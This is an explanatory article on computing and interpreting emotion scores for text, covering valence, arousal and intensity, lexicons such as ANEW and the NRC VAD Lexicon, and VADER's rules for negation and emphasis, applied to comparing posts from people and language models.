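# Measuring emotion in model-generated text: how valence and intensity scores are computed and how far they can be trusted

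## What an emotion score for a text claims to measure

An emotion score is a number or label that represents the emotion in a piece of text, such as how favourable a film review is or how much anger a tweet expresses. The field that develops programs to produce these scores is usually called sentiment analysis. It took shape around 2000, when researchers began to sort customer reviews automatically into positive and negative. *Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2020) describes its later spread to news, novels and social media. Researchers now apply the same programs to the output of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and report that one model writes more cheerfully or more flatly than another, or than people do.

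Suppose a researcher has 15,000 short social-media posts, 5,000 each from people, language model A and language model B, and wants to know which source is most positive and which is most intense. Any off-the-shelf program will score all the posts within minutes, and the three averages will almost certainly differ. Whether the researcher can use those differences to answer either question depends on what the scores measure.

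### Valence, arousal, intensity and discrete emotions

Valence is how positive or negative a word or text is. Arousal is how calm or excited the emotion is. Intensity is how strongly a text expresses an emotion. A discrete emotion is a named category such as anger, fear, joy or sadness. Four invented posts show how these can vary separately, and most readers would probably share the judgements about them.

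| Post | Valence | Arousal | Discrete emotion and its intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "WE WON!!! I can't stop shaking" | very positive | high | joy, strong |
| "Tea, rain on the window, nowhere to be" | positive | low | joy, mild |
| "Two years today. I still set a place for her" | very negative | low | sadness, strong |
| "Late train again. Typical" | slightly negative | middling | anger, mild |

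The third post expresses strong sadness but has low arousal, so arousal and intensity cannot be the same quantity. In *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity*, which describes a competition to predict the strength of emotion in tweets, Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez (2017) warn against confusing the two. Arousal and intensity are easy to confuse because many definitions of arousal contain the word "intensity".

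A model that scores one quantity well may score another poorly. In *Beyond Sentiment Classification*, Fabozzi, Kim and Goetzmann (2026) had two people rate 1,177 short conversational phrases separately for valence, arousal and the strength of eight emotions. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4 rate a test portion of the phrases. Its agreement with the human ratings, on a scale where 100 is perfect, was 93.3 for valence and 53.5 for arousal. Part of that gap may come from the human ratings, since people also agree less about arousal than about valence.

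"More positive" therefore translates fairly directly into a higher average valence, but "more intense" could mean higher arousal, stronger anger or joy on a scale for that emotion, or scores further from neutral in either direction. Suppose half of model A's posts score +0.8 for valence and half score −0.8, while every post from model B scores +0.2. Model B has the higher average valence, 0.2 against 0, but model A's posts lie four times as far from neutral. A report that called model B "more emotional" because its average is higher would rank the two models in the wrong order.

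### Dimensions and categories

Psychologists have described emotion in two main ways, and anyone building a scoring tool has to choose one or combine them. The dimensional view places each emotion on a few continuous scales. In the 1950s Charles Osgood and colleagues asked people to rate words between opposites such as good and bad or strong and weak, and found that good versus bad was the most prominent dimension of the words' associations. In 1980 James Russell found much the same structure in words for emotions. His dimensions were valence, arousal and dominance, which is the sense of control over a situation. Text researchers often leave dominance out, and it isn't needed for either question about the 15,000 posts.

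The category view treats emotions as distinct kinds. Paul Ekman's best-known list has six (anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise). Robert Plutchik's has eight, adding trust and anticipation. Other psychologists have proposed lists with as many as twenty or so entries. Ekman also held that these emotions are universal and have fixed facial expressions, but Mohammad (2021), in *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, counts many tenets of that theory as discredited or in question. The categories remain useful for text because people talk about their emotions in these words, and a researcher can count joyful posts without believing that joy is biologically basic.

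Buechel and Hahn (2022), who collected human ratings of valence, arousal and dominance for about 10,000 English sentences in *EmoBank*, point out that studies using emotion categories often choose incompatible sets, so their results can't be compared directly. Valence scores can still be compared across studies, even if one of them didn't measure arousal. Ekman's six categories also distinguish poorly between positive emotions, because joy is the only clearly positive one. If model A's posts are mostly grateful and model B's mostly proud, a tool that uses these categories has to label both as joy or miss them.

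Dimensions lose information too. Anger and fear are both negative and high in arousal, so a model that writes angry posts could score the same on both scales as one that writes frightened posts. To measure how much category information survives, Buechel and Hahn trained a simple program to predict category ratings of news headlines from ratings on the three dimensions. Its predictions correlated with human ratings at 0.78 for joy, 0.36 for disgust and 0.17 for surprise. Human raters did not agree well on surprise either, but their correlation of 0.36 was still about twice the program's. Surprise can be pleasant or unpleasant, which makes it hard to recover from a valence score.

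### Whose emotion the score describes

An emotion score for a text can refer to the emotion readers find in it (expressed emotion), the emotion the writer felt (felt emotion), or the emotion it arouses in readers (aroused or evoked emotion). Buechel and Hahn give the example of a headline, "Italy defeats France in the World Cup Final". The journalist may have felt nothing while writing it, but it will please Italian readers and upset French ones. Mohammad's survey gives a similar example, "The war in Syria has created a refugee crisis". The event is bad, but the speaker may be a newsreader who is only reporting it.

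Felt and expressed emotion differ in ordinary posts as well. Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, collected 7,200 posts, each combining text and an image, from 1,101 people in the UK and Ireland. For each post, participants named the emotion they had felt at the event behind it and the emotion they had expressed in it. The main emotion differed in about 10% of cases, from 2% of posts that expressed joy to 15% of those that expressed disgust. Participants tended to leave out negative feelings and seldom added feelings they had not had. They labelled old posts from memory, so the percentages are rough, but the pattern is what one would expect of people writing for an audience.

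Researchers sometimes label expressed emotion as felt emotion. The 2017 competition defined its scores as the intensity of emotion *felt* by the person tweeting, but the scores came from readers who saw only the tweets and guessed. A program that reproduces these scores has therefore learned to imitate readers. The wording of the question also affects the scores. For EmoBank, raters judged in one task what emotion the writer was expressing and in another what emotion the sentence would evoke in an average reader. For the same sentences, the ratings of evoked emotion were significantly further from neutral.

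An emotion score for a model's post concerns only the emotion the text expresses. Felt emotion can't be checked because there is no author who could report it. A researcher could ask model A what it felt, but the answer would be more generated text. Scoring a model's posts does not bear on whether the model feels anything. Even for human writers, Mohammad concludes in his ethics sheet that emotion scoring systems capture at best what someone is trying to convey or what an audience perceives.

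Aroused emotion is a legitimate subject, and for fiction it may be the main one; *LitArc-Bench* (2026) discusses the case for measuring readers' responses directly. But aroused emotion depends on who is reading, so a gap between model A and model B would partly reflect which readers the researcher recruited. Expressed emotion is also judged by readers, but they are all answering a question about the text. The researcher can mix posts from all three sources, hide where each came from, and ask the same readers the same question about every post.

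### "Uses more anger words" and "is angrier"

Many scores measure expressed emotion only indirectly, because they describe the words in a post and no reader has judged the post as a whole. In *Practical and Ethical Considerations* (2020), Mohammad, who has built several widely used word lists, advises researchers to report that "the use of anger words grew by 20%" rather than that anger grew by 20%. An increase in anger words probably indicates more anger, but nothing shows that the two grow in proportion.

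Suppose the human posts contain three anger words per hundred and model A's contain four. Anyone with the same list can check that model A uses a third more anger words than people do, but the count alone cannot establish that readers find its posts angrier. Lists of anger words include words that name anger, such as *rage*, and words that often accompany it, such as *negligence* and *betrayal*. If model A happened to produce more posts about court cases, its count would rise without any of its posts sounding angry. Saying that model A is itself angrier adds a claim about the model's inner state, for which these counts provide no evidence.

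Mohammad also recommends comparing totals rather than reporting them alone, since five anger words per hundred means little without another figure to compare it with. Mohammad warns, too, against drawing conclusions about a single sentence from the words in it. Both points suit the 15,000 posts, where the question is comparative and the quantities are averages over thousands of texts.

### Reliability and validity

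A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result. A ruler on a wall gives nearly the same height for a person every time, while a tape measure held by a friend gives results that vary more. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) borrows this comparison from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures traits nobody can observe directly.

Researchers often test the reliability of human ratings by splitting the judgements at random into two halves, computing scores from each half and correlating the two sets. Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez did this for 7,097 tweets and found correlations from 0.80 for anger to 0.88 for joy. These results support the conclusion that a new group of similar readers would rank the tweets in much the same way. Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez also took similar results on repetition as grounds for confidence that the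 scores capture the true intensity of the emotion, which is a stronger claim than the test supports.

Validity is whether a score measures what its users say it measures. A bathroom scale is a good measure of weight but a poor measure of fitness, since a sprinter and an office worker of the same height can weigh the same. Van der Wal and colleagues note that validity strictly belongs to the interpretation of a measurement in a particular context. A tool that is valid for film reviews may therefore not be valid for chatbot output.

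A score can therefore be perfectly repeatable and still be wrong. A program that looks up words returns the same number for the same post on every run, so it is completely reliable in this sense. But it may well score "Another Monday, and another week working my tail off", a sentence from Mohammad's survey, as neutral because no word in it is overtly negative, even though readers find frustration in it.

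More data does not reduce this kind of error. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) likens reliability to precision in statistics and validity to the absence of bias. If the random error in one post's valence score has a standard deviation of 0.5 on a scale from −1 to +1, averaging over 5,000 posts shrinks it to 0.5/√5,000, or about 0.007. A systematic error of 0.1 stays at 0.1 however many posts there are. It cancels when the researcher subtracts one average from another if it is the same for all three sources, but if it affects model A's posts and not the human ones, the result is a gap of 0.1 that no reader would find, with a very small margin of error.

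A score labelled "anger" needs evidence that it measures anger. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) describes the standard requirement in the social sciences that a measure should correlate with other measures of related things and stay distinct from nuisance factors, which for posts would include length and topic. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), a review of papers that used language models to measure social concepts, found that validity checks were limited and inconsistent, and that eight measurement tasks in six papers had no reported checks.

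### Three ways to produce a score

A lexicon method looks up each word of a post in a list that gives an emotion category or score for every entry, then counts or averages the results. A lexicon with rules, such as the widely used tool VADER, does the same lookup, then adjusts the result for features like negation and exclamation marks. A trained classifier learns from texts that people have labelled, then assigns labels or scores to new ones. Researchers now also prompt general-purpose language models to label or score texts.

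## Scoring valence and intensity by looking up words in a lexicon

A lexicon score combines the numbers attached to a post's words into one figure. Anyone with the lexicon can redo the calculation by hand and see which words produced the result. The arithmetic is short but involves several choices, and researchers who choose differently can rank the same sources of posts in different orders.

### How people's judgements become word scores

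Margaret Bradley and Peter Lang published the Affective Norms for English Words (ANEW), a list of 1,034 words, in 1999. According to *ANEW*, a page in sentibank's archive of sentiment word lists, undergraduates in an introductory psychology class rated each word from 1 to 9 for valence (which ANEW calls pleasure), arousal and dominance. Cartoon figures marked the ends of the scale, with a frowning figure at the low end for valence and a smiling one at the high end. A word's score is the average of its ratings. For valence, *triumphant* scores 8.82, *paper* 5.20 and *funeral* 1.39.

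These ratings measure the emotion a word arouses in the reader. The instructions described one end of the valence scale as feeling happy, pleased or hopeful. Dodds and Danforth (2009), in *Measuring the happiness of large-scale written expression*, used ANEW on song lyrics, blogs and presidential speeches, and acknowledged that it captures how readers receive a text more than what its author meant to convey. The ratings are a slight mismatch for the 15,000 posts, which are being scored for the emotion they express.

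Makers of later lists asked raters about association instead. For the NRC Emotion Lexicon (NRC is the National Research Council Canada), Mohammad and Turney (2013), in *Crowdsourcing a Word–Emotion Association Lexicon*, recruited raters on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online work platform, to judge words against Plutchik's eight emotions. They tried two wordings of the question, and raters agreed markedly more about which emotions a word is associated with than about which emotions it evokes. *Lexicons for Sentiment, Affect, and Connotation*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2020), describes the rest of the procedure. Raters first picked the word's closest synonym, to fix its sense in their minds, then rated each association as absent, weak, moderate or strong. The makers took the majority answer and reduced the four levels to 0 (absent or weak) and 1 (moderate or strong). *Worry*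 has a 1 for fear, sadness and anticipation. A word moderately associated with fear therefore scores the same for fear as a word strongly associated with it.

Finer scores are harder to collect, because people use number scales inconsistently. One rater may give a word 7.9 where another gives it 6.2, the same rater may give a different score a day later, and some raters keep to one part of the scale. Mohammad (2018), in *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance*, avoided this with best-worst scaling, a method from marketing research that asks only for comparisons. A rater sees four words and picks the highest and the lowest on the quality being rated. In a sample question about anger, the words are *tree*, *grrr*, *boiling* and *vexed*, and the expected answers are *boiling* for most anger and *tree* for least. Those two picks give the order of every pair except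 *grrr* and *vexed*, which is five of the six possible pairs.

Mohammad built 40,014 such sets from 20,007 words, so that each word appeared in eight sets, and had at least six people judge each set. That gives at least 48 judgements per word for each dimension. The score is the share of "best" picks minus the share of "worst" picks:

score = (times picked highest − times picked lowest) ÷ times judged

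If raters picked a word as most positive in 30 of 48 judgements and least positive in 6, its score is (30 − 6)/48, or 0.5. These scores can range from −1 to 1, and Mohammad rescaled them to range from 0 to 1, which turns 0.5 into 0.75.

The resulting list is version 1 of the NRC Valence, Arousal, and Dominance (VAD) Lexicon. Its split-half reliability was 0.95 for valence and 0.90 for arousal, compared with 0.91 and 0.69 for a 2013 list by Amy Warriner and colleagues, which used a rating scale. On the words they share, the two lists correlate at 0.81 for valence but only 0.62 for arousal. Random error doesn't fully explain the low arousal correlation, because two noisy measures of the same quantity should correlate at about the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which is 0.79 here. The two lists' arousal scores therefore seem to measure somewhat different things, so a finding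 that model A writes more calmly than people is worth checking with both.

*NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) enlarged the list to 55,001 terms, including 10,073 phrases such as *rock bottom*. For the new terms, Mohammad went back to a rating scale, from −3 (very negative) to 3 (very positive), and had nine people rate each term. Split-half reliability was 0.99 for valence, 0.98 for arousal and 0.96 for dominance, higher than best-worst scaling had given in 2018. This result conflicts somewhat with the earlier argument against rating scales. Hidden control questions, used to remove careless raters, may partly explain it, though the first version used them too. These figures measure the reliability of the word scores, not the validity of a score for a whole post.

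Version 1 runs from 0 to 1 and version 2 from −1 to 1. To convert an old score to the new scale, double it and subtract 1. Confusing the scales leads to misread results, because a valence of 0.3 is below the middle in version 1 and above it in version 2. The mistake is easy to make, since the lexicon's home page, Mohammad's *The NRC Valence, Arousal, and Dominance (NRC-VAD) Lexicon*, offers version 2.1 for download beside a summary that gives the old range. A valence of 0 on the new scale also has two meanings. For a term added since version 1, it means the ratings averaged out as neither positive nor negative. For a term from version 1, it means raters picked the word as most positive as often as they picked it as least positive.

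The table lists the most important lexicons for this kind of work. LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) is a set of word categories that psychologists built to study social and mental processes through language. The figure for the size of the NRC Emotion Lexicon comes from Mohammad's overview page, *Sentiment And Emotion Lexicons*.

| Lexicon | Size | What each entry holds |
|---|---|---|
| LIWC (2007) | over 2,300 words and word beginnings | membership in any of 73 categories, including positive emotion, anger and sadness |
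| NRC Emotion Lexicon | 14,182 words | 0 or 1 for eight emotions, and for positive and negative |
| ANEW | 1,034 words | valence, arousal and dominance, 1 to 9 |
| NRC VAD, version 1 | about 20,000 words | valence, arousal and dominance, 0 to 1 |
| NRC VAD, version 2 | over 55,000 words and phrases | valence, arousal and dominance, −1 to 1 |
| NRC Emotion Intensity Lexicon | about 1,500 entries per emotion | strength of association with that emotion, 0 to 1 |

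### The word-share formula

With a list of categories, such as LIWC or the NRC Emotion Lexicon, a program counts:

share of a category = 100 × (words in the post that belong to the category) ÷ (all words in the post)

If *worry* is its only match in the NRC Emotion Lexicon, the 12-word post "Slight worry about the train but we should still make it home" scores 8.3% each for fear, sadness and anticipation. Without that word, it would score 0 for all three. If one of the other words also matched fear, the fear score would be 16.7%, with no possible value in between. For one short post, the share of fear words therefore shows little more than whether a fear word is present. It becomes useful when a researcher averages it over thousands of posts.

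Some researchers divide by the number of emotion words instead of all words, and this can reverse a comparison. Suppose that in every 200 words people use 12 emotion words, 4 of them for anger, while model A uses 6 emotion words, 3 of them for anger. Anger words are then a larger share of all words in the human posts (2% against 1.5%) but a larger share of emotion words in model A's posts (50% against 33%). The share of all words measures how often a reader meets an anger word, while the share of emotion words describes the mix of emotions among the emotion words.

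Lexicon categories need checking before use. LIWC stores many entries as word beginnings, so *joy\** matches *joyful* and *joyous* but also *joystick*. Its positive-emotion list also includes *interest* and *value*, which will match posts about interest rates or property values. In the NRC Emotion Lexicon, *sweetheart* counts towards joy and trust but also towards sadness. One likely reason is that raters judged each sense of a word separately. Mohammad explains in the 2020 guidance on using lexicons that the word-level list keeps the emotions that a majority found in any sense.

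### The mean-score formula

With a list of numbers, such as ANEW or the NRC VAD Lexicon, a program averages the scores of the words it finds:

mean valence = (sum of the valence scores of the matched words) ÷ (number of matched words)

A word that occurs twice counts twice in the average. Dodds and Danforth illustrate the formula with "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". ANEW contains three of the sentence's nine words, *quick* (6.64), *lazy* (4.38) and *dog* (7.57), and their average is 6.20.

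The formula ignores the other six words. A program might by mistake count them as 0 and divide by nine, which gives 2.07, close to the score for *trauma* (2.10). Counting them as neutral, at 5, gives 5.40. On a list that runs from −1 to 1, counting unmatched words as 0 is the same as counting them as neutral, and it pulls every post's score towards the middle, especially for posts with few matches. Ignoring unmatched words is the usual choice, and a paper should state it.

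Coverage is the share of a text's words that the lexicon contains, and the program ignores the rest. Dodds and Danforth found that ANEW's coverage of four large collections ranged from 3.5% of the words in State of the Union addresses to 9.2% of the words in song titles, with 5.5% for blog sentences containing the word *feel*. At the blog rate, a 20-word post contains about one ANEW word on average. If the matches fell at random, about a third of such posts would contain none and so have no score. The researcher then has to drop those posts or call them neutral. If the researcher drops them, the average describes only posts with listed words, and if model A has fewer unscored posts than people do, the two averages describe different kinds of post. A table of results should therefore give the coverage and the share of unscored posts for each source.

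A larger lexicon leaves fewer posts without a score, but most of its extra words carry little emotion and pull the average toward the middle of the scale. In version 1 of the NRC VAD Lexicon, the valence of *vacation* is 0.840, of *whistle* 0.653 and of *consolation* 0.408. A post that matches only these three words averages 0.634, while a post that matches only *vacation* averages 0.840. Many researchers therefore drop words near the middle of the scale. Mohammad suggests keeping words below 0.33 and above 0.67 on the 0-to-1 scale, but says other cut-offs, such as 0.2 and 0.8, are also suitable. Since no single cut-off is correct, it is sensible to try two or three and check whether the order of the sources stays the same.

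Most lexicons contain mainly dictionary forms, so a program may not find a match for *funerals* unless it first reduces the word to *funeral*, a step called lemmatising. But a program that turns *stressed* into *stress* will miss the NRC Emotion Intensity Lexicon's separate entry for *stressed*, which has a score of 0.531 for fear. Looking up the original form first, and the dictionary form only if that fails, avoids most of these problems.

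A program that looks up *rock* and *bottom* separately is likely to find nothing sad about *rock bottom*. Mohammad (2025), in *Breaking Bad*, grouped 8,330 two-word phrases by the valence of each word, using seven levels per word (49 combinations). Low-valence phrases came from two neutral words more often than from any other combination. Negative phrases also outnumbered positive ones in each of three groups: idioms, noun compounds and verbs with particles. A word-by-word lookup therefore probably misses more negative emotion than positive and makes idiomatic text look more cheerful than it is. Version 2 of the VAD lexicon can reduce this problem, but only if the program searches for whole phrases before single words.

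### Averages that hide strong words

Strong words with opposite valence can also cancel out in an average. *Love* scores 8.72 in ANEW and *funeral* 1.39, so a post that matches only these two words averages 5.06, almost exactly the middle of the scale and slightly below *paper*. But a reader probably wouldn't call "So much love at the funeral today" neutral. A partial remedy, from Mohammad's guidance, is to report separate averages for high-valence and low-valence words, which for this post would be 8.72 and 1.39.

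Researchers can combine posts by scoring each one and averaging the scores, or by pooling all the words from a source and taking a single mean, as Dodds and Danforth do. If one post matches only *funeral* and another matches *love*, *paradise* (8.72) and *triumphant*, the posts score 1.39 and 8.75, and the average of the two is 5.07. Pooling the four words gives 6.91, because the second post has three times the weight. Pooling measures a source's vocabulary as a whole, while averaging the post scores measures its typical post. If model A writes longer posts when it is being cheerful, the two methods will give it different positivity scores.

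### Three meanings of intensity

Each of the three meanings of "more intense" has its own formula.

The first candidate for an intensity score is the average arousal score of the matched words. This fits Jurafsky and Martin's chapter, which defines arousal as the intensity of emotion that something provokes, but quiet sadness scores low on this measure.

A second approach is to average word scores from a lexicon built to measure intensity. *Word Affect Intensities* (Mohammad, 2017) used best-worst scaling to build the NRC Emotion Intensity Lexicon, with a separate set of comparisons for each emotion. The scores have a split-half reliability of about 0.91. For anger, *outraged* scores 0.964, *suspicious* 0.484 and *nurture* 0.059.

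Annotators compared words separately for each emotion, so scores for different emotions are not on a common scale. The top example for anger is *outraged* at 0.964 and the top example for sadness is *sad* at 0.844, but nobody compared the two words, so the gap is not evidence that *outraged* is stronger. Comparing the intensity of model A's anger words with that of anger words in human posts is therefore safer than comparing the intensity of its anger with that of its sadness.

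Averaging also means that adding an anger word can lower a post's anger score. A post that matches only *outraged* scores 0.964, but if it also contains *suspicious*, the average falls to 0.724. Adding up the scores and dividing by the length of the post avoids this, but the result then combines the strength of the anger words with their number.

The remaining measure is the distance of valence from neutral, in either direction. It needs no additional lexicon, but the result depends heavily on the order of the steps. For the post with *love* and *funeral*, taking each word's distance from 5 and then averaging gives 3.67 out of a maximum of 4, while averaging first and then taking the distance gives 0.06. Taking the distances first preserves the strength of mixed posts, but it also counts words such as *funeral* that may be there only because of the topic.

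*Learning and Evaluating Emotion Lexicons for 91 Languages* (2020) includes sample entries for comparing the three measures on the same words. The entries rate valence and arousal from 1 to 9 and the strength of five emotions from 1 to 5. The emotion ratings can stand in for an emotion intensity lexicon. Suppose we score two posts, "Sunshine at last" and "Nuclear talks again", and the only words in them that match the lexicon are *sunshine* and *nuclear*. The table also includes a third word, *terrorism*.

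| Only matched word | Arousal | Strongest emotion | Distance of valence from 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *sunshine* | 5.3 | joy, 4.2 | 3.1 |
| *nuclear* | 7.3 | fear, 3.2 | 0.7 |
| *terrorism* | 7.4 | fear, 3.9 | 3.4 |

The nuclear post is clearly more intense than the sunshine post by arousal, but less intense by emotion strength and distance from neutral. By distance from neutral, the sunshine post is more than four times as intense. When *terrorism* is included, each measure gives a different order. From most to least intense, the order is *terrorism*, *nuclear*, *sunshine* by arousal; *sunshine*, *terrorism*, *nuclear* by emotion strength; and *terrorism*, *sunshine*, *nuclear* by distance from neutral.

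None of these rankings is a mistake. *Nuclear* is an agitating word with a valence near the middle of the scale (4.3), and *sunshine* is pleasant but only moderately exciting. But if a paper reports that model A's posts are "less intense" without naming the formula, readers can't tell which kind of intensity it means. For the question about the 15,000 posts, a researcher should choose one of the three meanings before looking at the scores, or report all three under their own names.

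### Checking a lexicon against the posts

Mohammad, who makes emotion lexicons, warns that many listed words are only associated with an emotion, and that most entries describe a word's dominant sense. Relying on the dominant sense usually does little harm in general text, but a word's most common sense may be different in a specialised field, and the entry then needs correcting or removing. The Emotion Intensity Lexicon is an exception. Raters filling in its anger questionnaire were instructed that if any meaning of a word was strongly associated with anger, they should judge that meaning, with *mad* given as the example. A lookup therefore scores "mad about this song" using the angry sense of *mad*.

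Mohammad also stresses that the scores are relative. A higher valence score means only that a word is more positive than words with lower scores. In lists made by best-worst scaling, the midpoint need not separate positive words from negative ones, because a word's score depends on the words it was compared with. If a list contained mostly unpleasant words, a neutral word would be judged the most positive in many comparisons and score well above the middle.

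Dodds and Danforth also found that most of the texts they studied had an average ANEW valence between 4.5 and 7.5, and that song lyrics fell from about 6.4 before 1980 to about 6.1 afterwards. Both lyric averages are above 5, but that is little evidence that the songs are happy. The decline is more reliable. When Dodds and Danforth repeated the analysis with random subsets of 750 ANEW words, the level varied with the subset, but the decline appeared every time. The equivalent test for the posts is to leave out random parts of the lexicon and recompute the gap between model A and people. If the gap changes sign from one subset to another, a handful of words is producing it.

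Mohammad's most practical tip is to look at the commonest matched words in the data and remove the entries that don't fit. A formula from Dodds and Danforth makes this more precise, since it gives the amount that each word adds to the difference between two texts. For model A and the human posts:

contribution of a word = (its share of matched words in model A's posts − its share in the human posts) × (its valence − the mean valence of the human posts)

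The contributions of all the words add up to the whole gap. Suppose the human posts average 6.0 and model A's posts 6.3, and that *love* makes up 3% of the matched words in the human posts and 6% in model A's. Its contribution is the increase in its share, 0.03, times the distance of its score above the human average, 2.72. That comes to about 0.08, or 27% of the gap of 0.3. The researcher can then read the posts that contain *love*. If many of them use variations on "I'd love to hear your thoughts", more than a quarter of model A's extra positivity may come from a polite stock phrase. If the researcher removes an entry from the lexicon, it has to be removed for all three sources, or the removal will itself create a difference.

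Dodds and Danforth share Mohammad's caution about single sentences and consider their method suitable only for large texts, because it doesn't account for how words combine. Five thousand 20-word posts contain 100,000 words, which would give about 5,500 matches per source at ANEW's coverage of blogs. That is a reasonable basis for comparing averages, but the scores can't reliably pick out model A's hundred angriest posts, because one word can decide the score of a 12-word post.

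## How VADER adds rules for negation and emphasis

A plain lookup gives "The food here is good" and "The food here is not good" the same valence, because *good* is the only emotion word in either sentence. VADER (Valence Aware Dictionary for sEntiment Reasoning) starts with a similar lookup, then adjusts the word scores for nearby words, capital letters and punctuation. Hutto and Gilbert (2014) designed it for social-media posts. It is free, needs no training data and runs in seconds on a laptop, so it is an easy choice for a job like scoring the 15,000 posts.

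VADER's main output is the compound score, a single number between −1 and +1 for each text. Hutto and Gilbert call this "sentiment intensity", but it is a valence score. Its sign shows whether the text is positive or negative, and its distance from 0 shows how far the text is from neutral. VADER does not measure arousal or distinguish anger from sadness.

### How the lexicon was built

Hutto and Gilbert began with existing word lists, including LIWC and ANEW, and added emoticons, abbreviations such as *LOL* and slang such as *meh*, all common in online posts. Ten people on Mechanical Turk rated each of the more than 9,000 candidates from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). Hutto and Gilbert kept every candidate with a nonzero average rating and a standard deviation below 2.5, which left just over 7,500. *Great* scores 3.1, *good* 1.9, *okay* 0.9, *sucks* −1.5 and *horrible*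 −2.5.

Raters were told to give the score they thought "most other people" would choose. In pilot tests, this wording reduced the spread of the ratings without changing the averages much. It suits a tool meant to reflect a typical reader, but it also means the spread of the ratings understates how much readers differ.

The limit of 2.5 is loose in any case. If six raters gave a word +2 and four gave it −2, its average would be 0.4 and its standard deviation about 2, so it would stay in the lexicon as mildly positive. The lexicon file also holds each entry's standard deviation and all ten ratings, according to *Resources and Dataset Descriptions* in the original vaderSentiment documentation, though the program uses only the average. A researcher can therefore list the most disputed entries and check how often they occur in the posts.

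Because VADER's lexicon leaves out words with an average rating of 0, VADER treats neutral words and unknown words identically. Low coverage can therefore mean either that a post is neutral or that the lexicon lacks its vocabulary.

### From word scores to the compound score

The steps below follow *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader* (Hutto, Klein and colleagues), the version of VADER in the Natural Language Toolkit (NLTK), a free Python library.

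1. Split the post at spaces, drop one-character items and strip punctuation from the ends of words. Most emoticons stay whole.
2. Look up each word. A word that isn't in the lexicon scores 0.
3. If an emotion word is in capitals and at least one other word in the post is not, move its score 0.733 further from 0.
4. Check the three words before the emotion word, starting with the nearest. A strengthening word such as *very* or *extremely* moves the score 0.293 further from 0, and a weakening word such as *slightly* moves it 0.293 closer. The step shrinks to 95% of its size if the degree word is two words back and 90% if it is three back.
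5. In the same pass, multiply the score by −0.74 for a negation, such as *not*, *never*, *without* or any word containing *n't*.
6. If the post contains *but*, multiply every score before it by 0.5 and every score after it by 1.5.
7. Add up the scores. Then move the sum further from 0 by 0.292 for each exclamation mark, counting at most four. Two or three question marks add 0.18 each, and four or more add 0.96 in total.
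8. Convert the sum, s, to the compound score:

compound = s ÷ √(s² + 15)

The last step converts any sum s into a compound score between −1 and +1. For "The food here is good", s is 1.9, so the compound score is 1.9 ÷ √(3.61 + 15) = 0.44. The table gives the same calculation for some variations of this sentence.

| Post | Calculation of s | s | Compound score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The food here is good | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.44 |
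| The food here is very good | 1.9 + 0.293 | 2.193 | 0.49 |
| The food here is GOOD | 1.9 + 0.733 | 2.633 | 0.56 |
| The food here is good!!! | 1.9 + 3 × 0.292 | 2.776 | 0.58 |
| The food here is not good | 1.9 × −0.74 | −1.406 | −0.34 |
| The food here is great, but the service is horrible | 3.1 × 0.5 − 2.5 × 1.5 | −2.2 | −0.49 |

Published outputs match this arithmetic. vaderSentiment's *Python Code Example* lists 0.4404 for "The book was good", where *good* is the only word in VADER's lexicon. PyPI's *VADER-Sentiment-Analysis*, which describes an early release, lists −0.3612 for "Today sux", −0.4199 for "Today sux!" and −0.5461 for "Today SUX!". The sums calculated by hand for these three sentences are −1.5, −1.792 and −2.525, which convert to exactly those scores.

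Because of the *but* rule, the order of the clauses strongly affects the score. "The service is horrible, but the food here is great" contains the same two judgements as the last row of the table but scores 0.66 instead of −0.49. With *and*, either order scores 0.15. Readers probably give more weight to what follows *but*, though VADER has no such rule for *however* or *although*.

### Phrases that the rules misread

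Negation multiplies a word's score by −0.74, so negating a stronger word gives a stronger opposite score. "Not great" therefore scores −0.51, well below "not good" at −0.34 and close to "horrible" at −0.54. Most readers would take "not great" as a mild complaint. Negating a negative word makes its score positive, and vaderSentiment lists 0.431 for "At least it isn't a horrible book", almost the same as for "The book was good". Adding *very* to "not good" lowers the score to −0.39 because the program strengthens *good* before reversing it.

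Hutto and Gilbert report that checking the three words before a sentiment word catches nearly 90% of the cases in which negation reverses the meaning of a text. The NLTK code misses the negation in their own example, "The food here isn't really all that great", because *isn't* is four words before *great*. *Really* is three words before *great* and strengthens it, so the sum is 3.1 + 0.9 × 0.293, or 3.36, and the sentence scores 0.66.

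VADER also gives *hardly* and *barely* the same weakening effect as *kind of*, so "The food here is hardly good" scores 0.38, which is still clearly positive. One line of the code, apparently written for phrases like "never so good", multiplies the score by 1.25 whenever *so* or *this* comes directly before an emotion word that has at least three words before it. "The food here is so good" therefore scores 0.58, as much as "good" with three exclamation marks, while "very good" scores 0.49. If model A uses *so* where people use *very*, its posts will look more positive for that reason alone.

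The three-word window also crosses sentence boundaries, because the program has already stripped the punctuation. In "Why not? Good food", VADER treats *not* as negating *good* and gives the post a score of −0.34.

### Where the sizes of the rules came from

To find the rules, Hutto and Gilbert used another sentiment program to pick the 400 most positive and 400 most negative of 10,000 random tweets. Two experts then rated these and looked for features that changed how strong the sentiment seemed. The rules therefore describe how people express emphasis.

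Hutto and Gilbert then ran an experiment to measure the size of the effects. They chose 30 baseline tweets and wrote six to ten variations of each, changing only features such as punctuation or capitals. For example, the variations of "Yay. Another good phone interview." included "YAY. Another GOOD phone interview." and "Yay!! Another good phone interview!!". They mixed the resulting 200 tweets with 800 ordinary ones and asked 30 people to rate all 1,000. Capitals moved the average rating 0.733 further from neutral and a degree word moved it 0.293, and VADER's code uses these two values.

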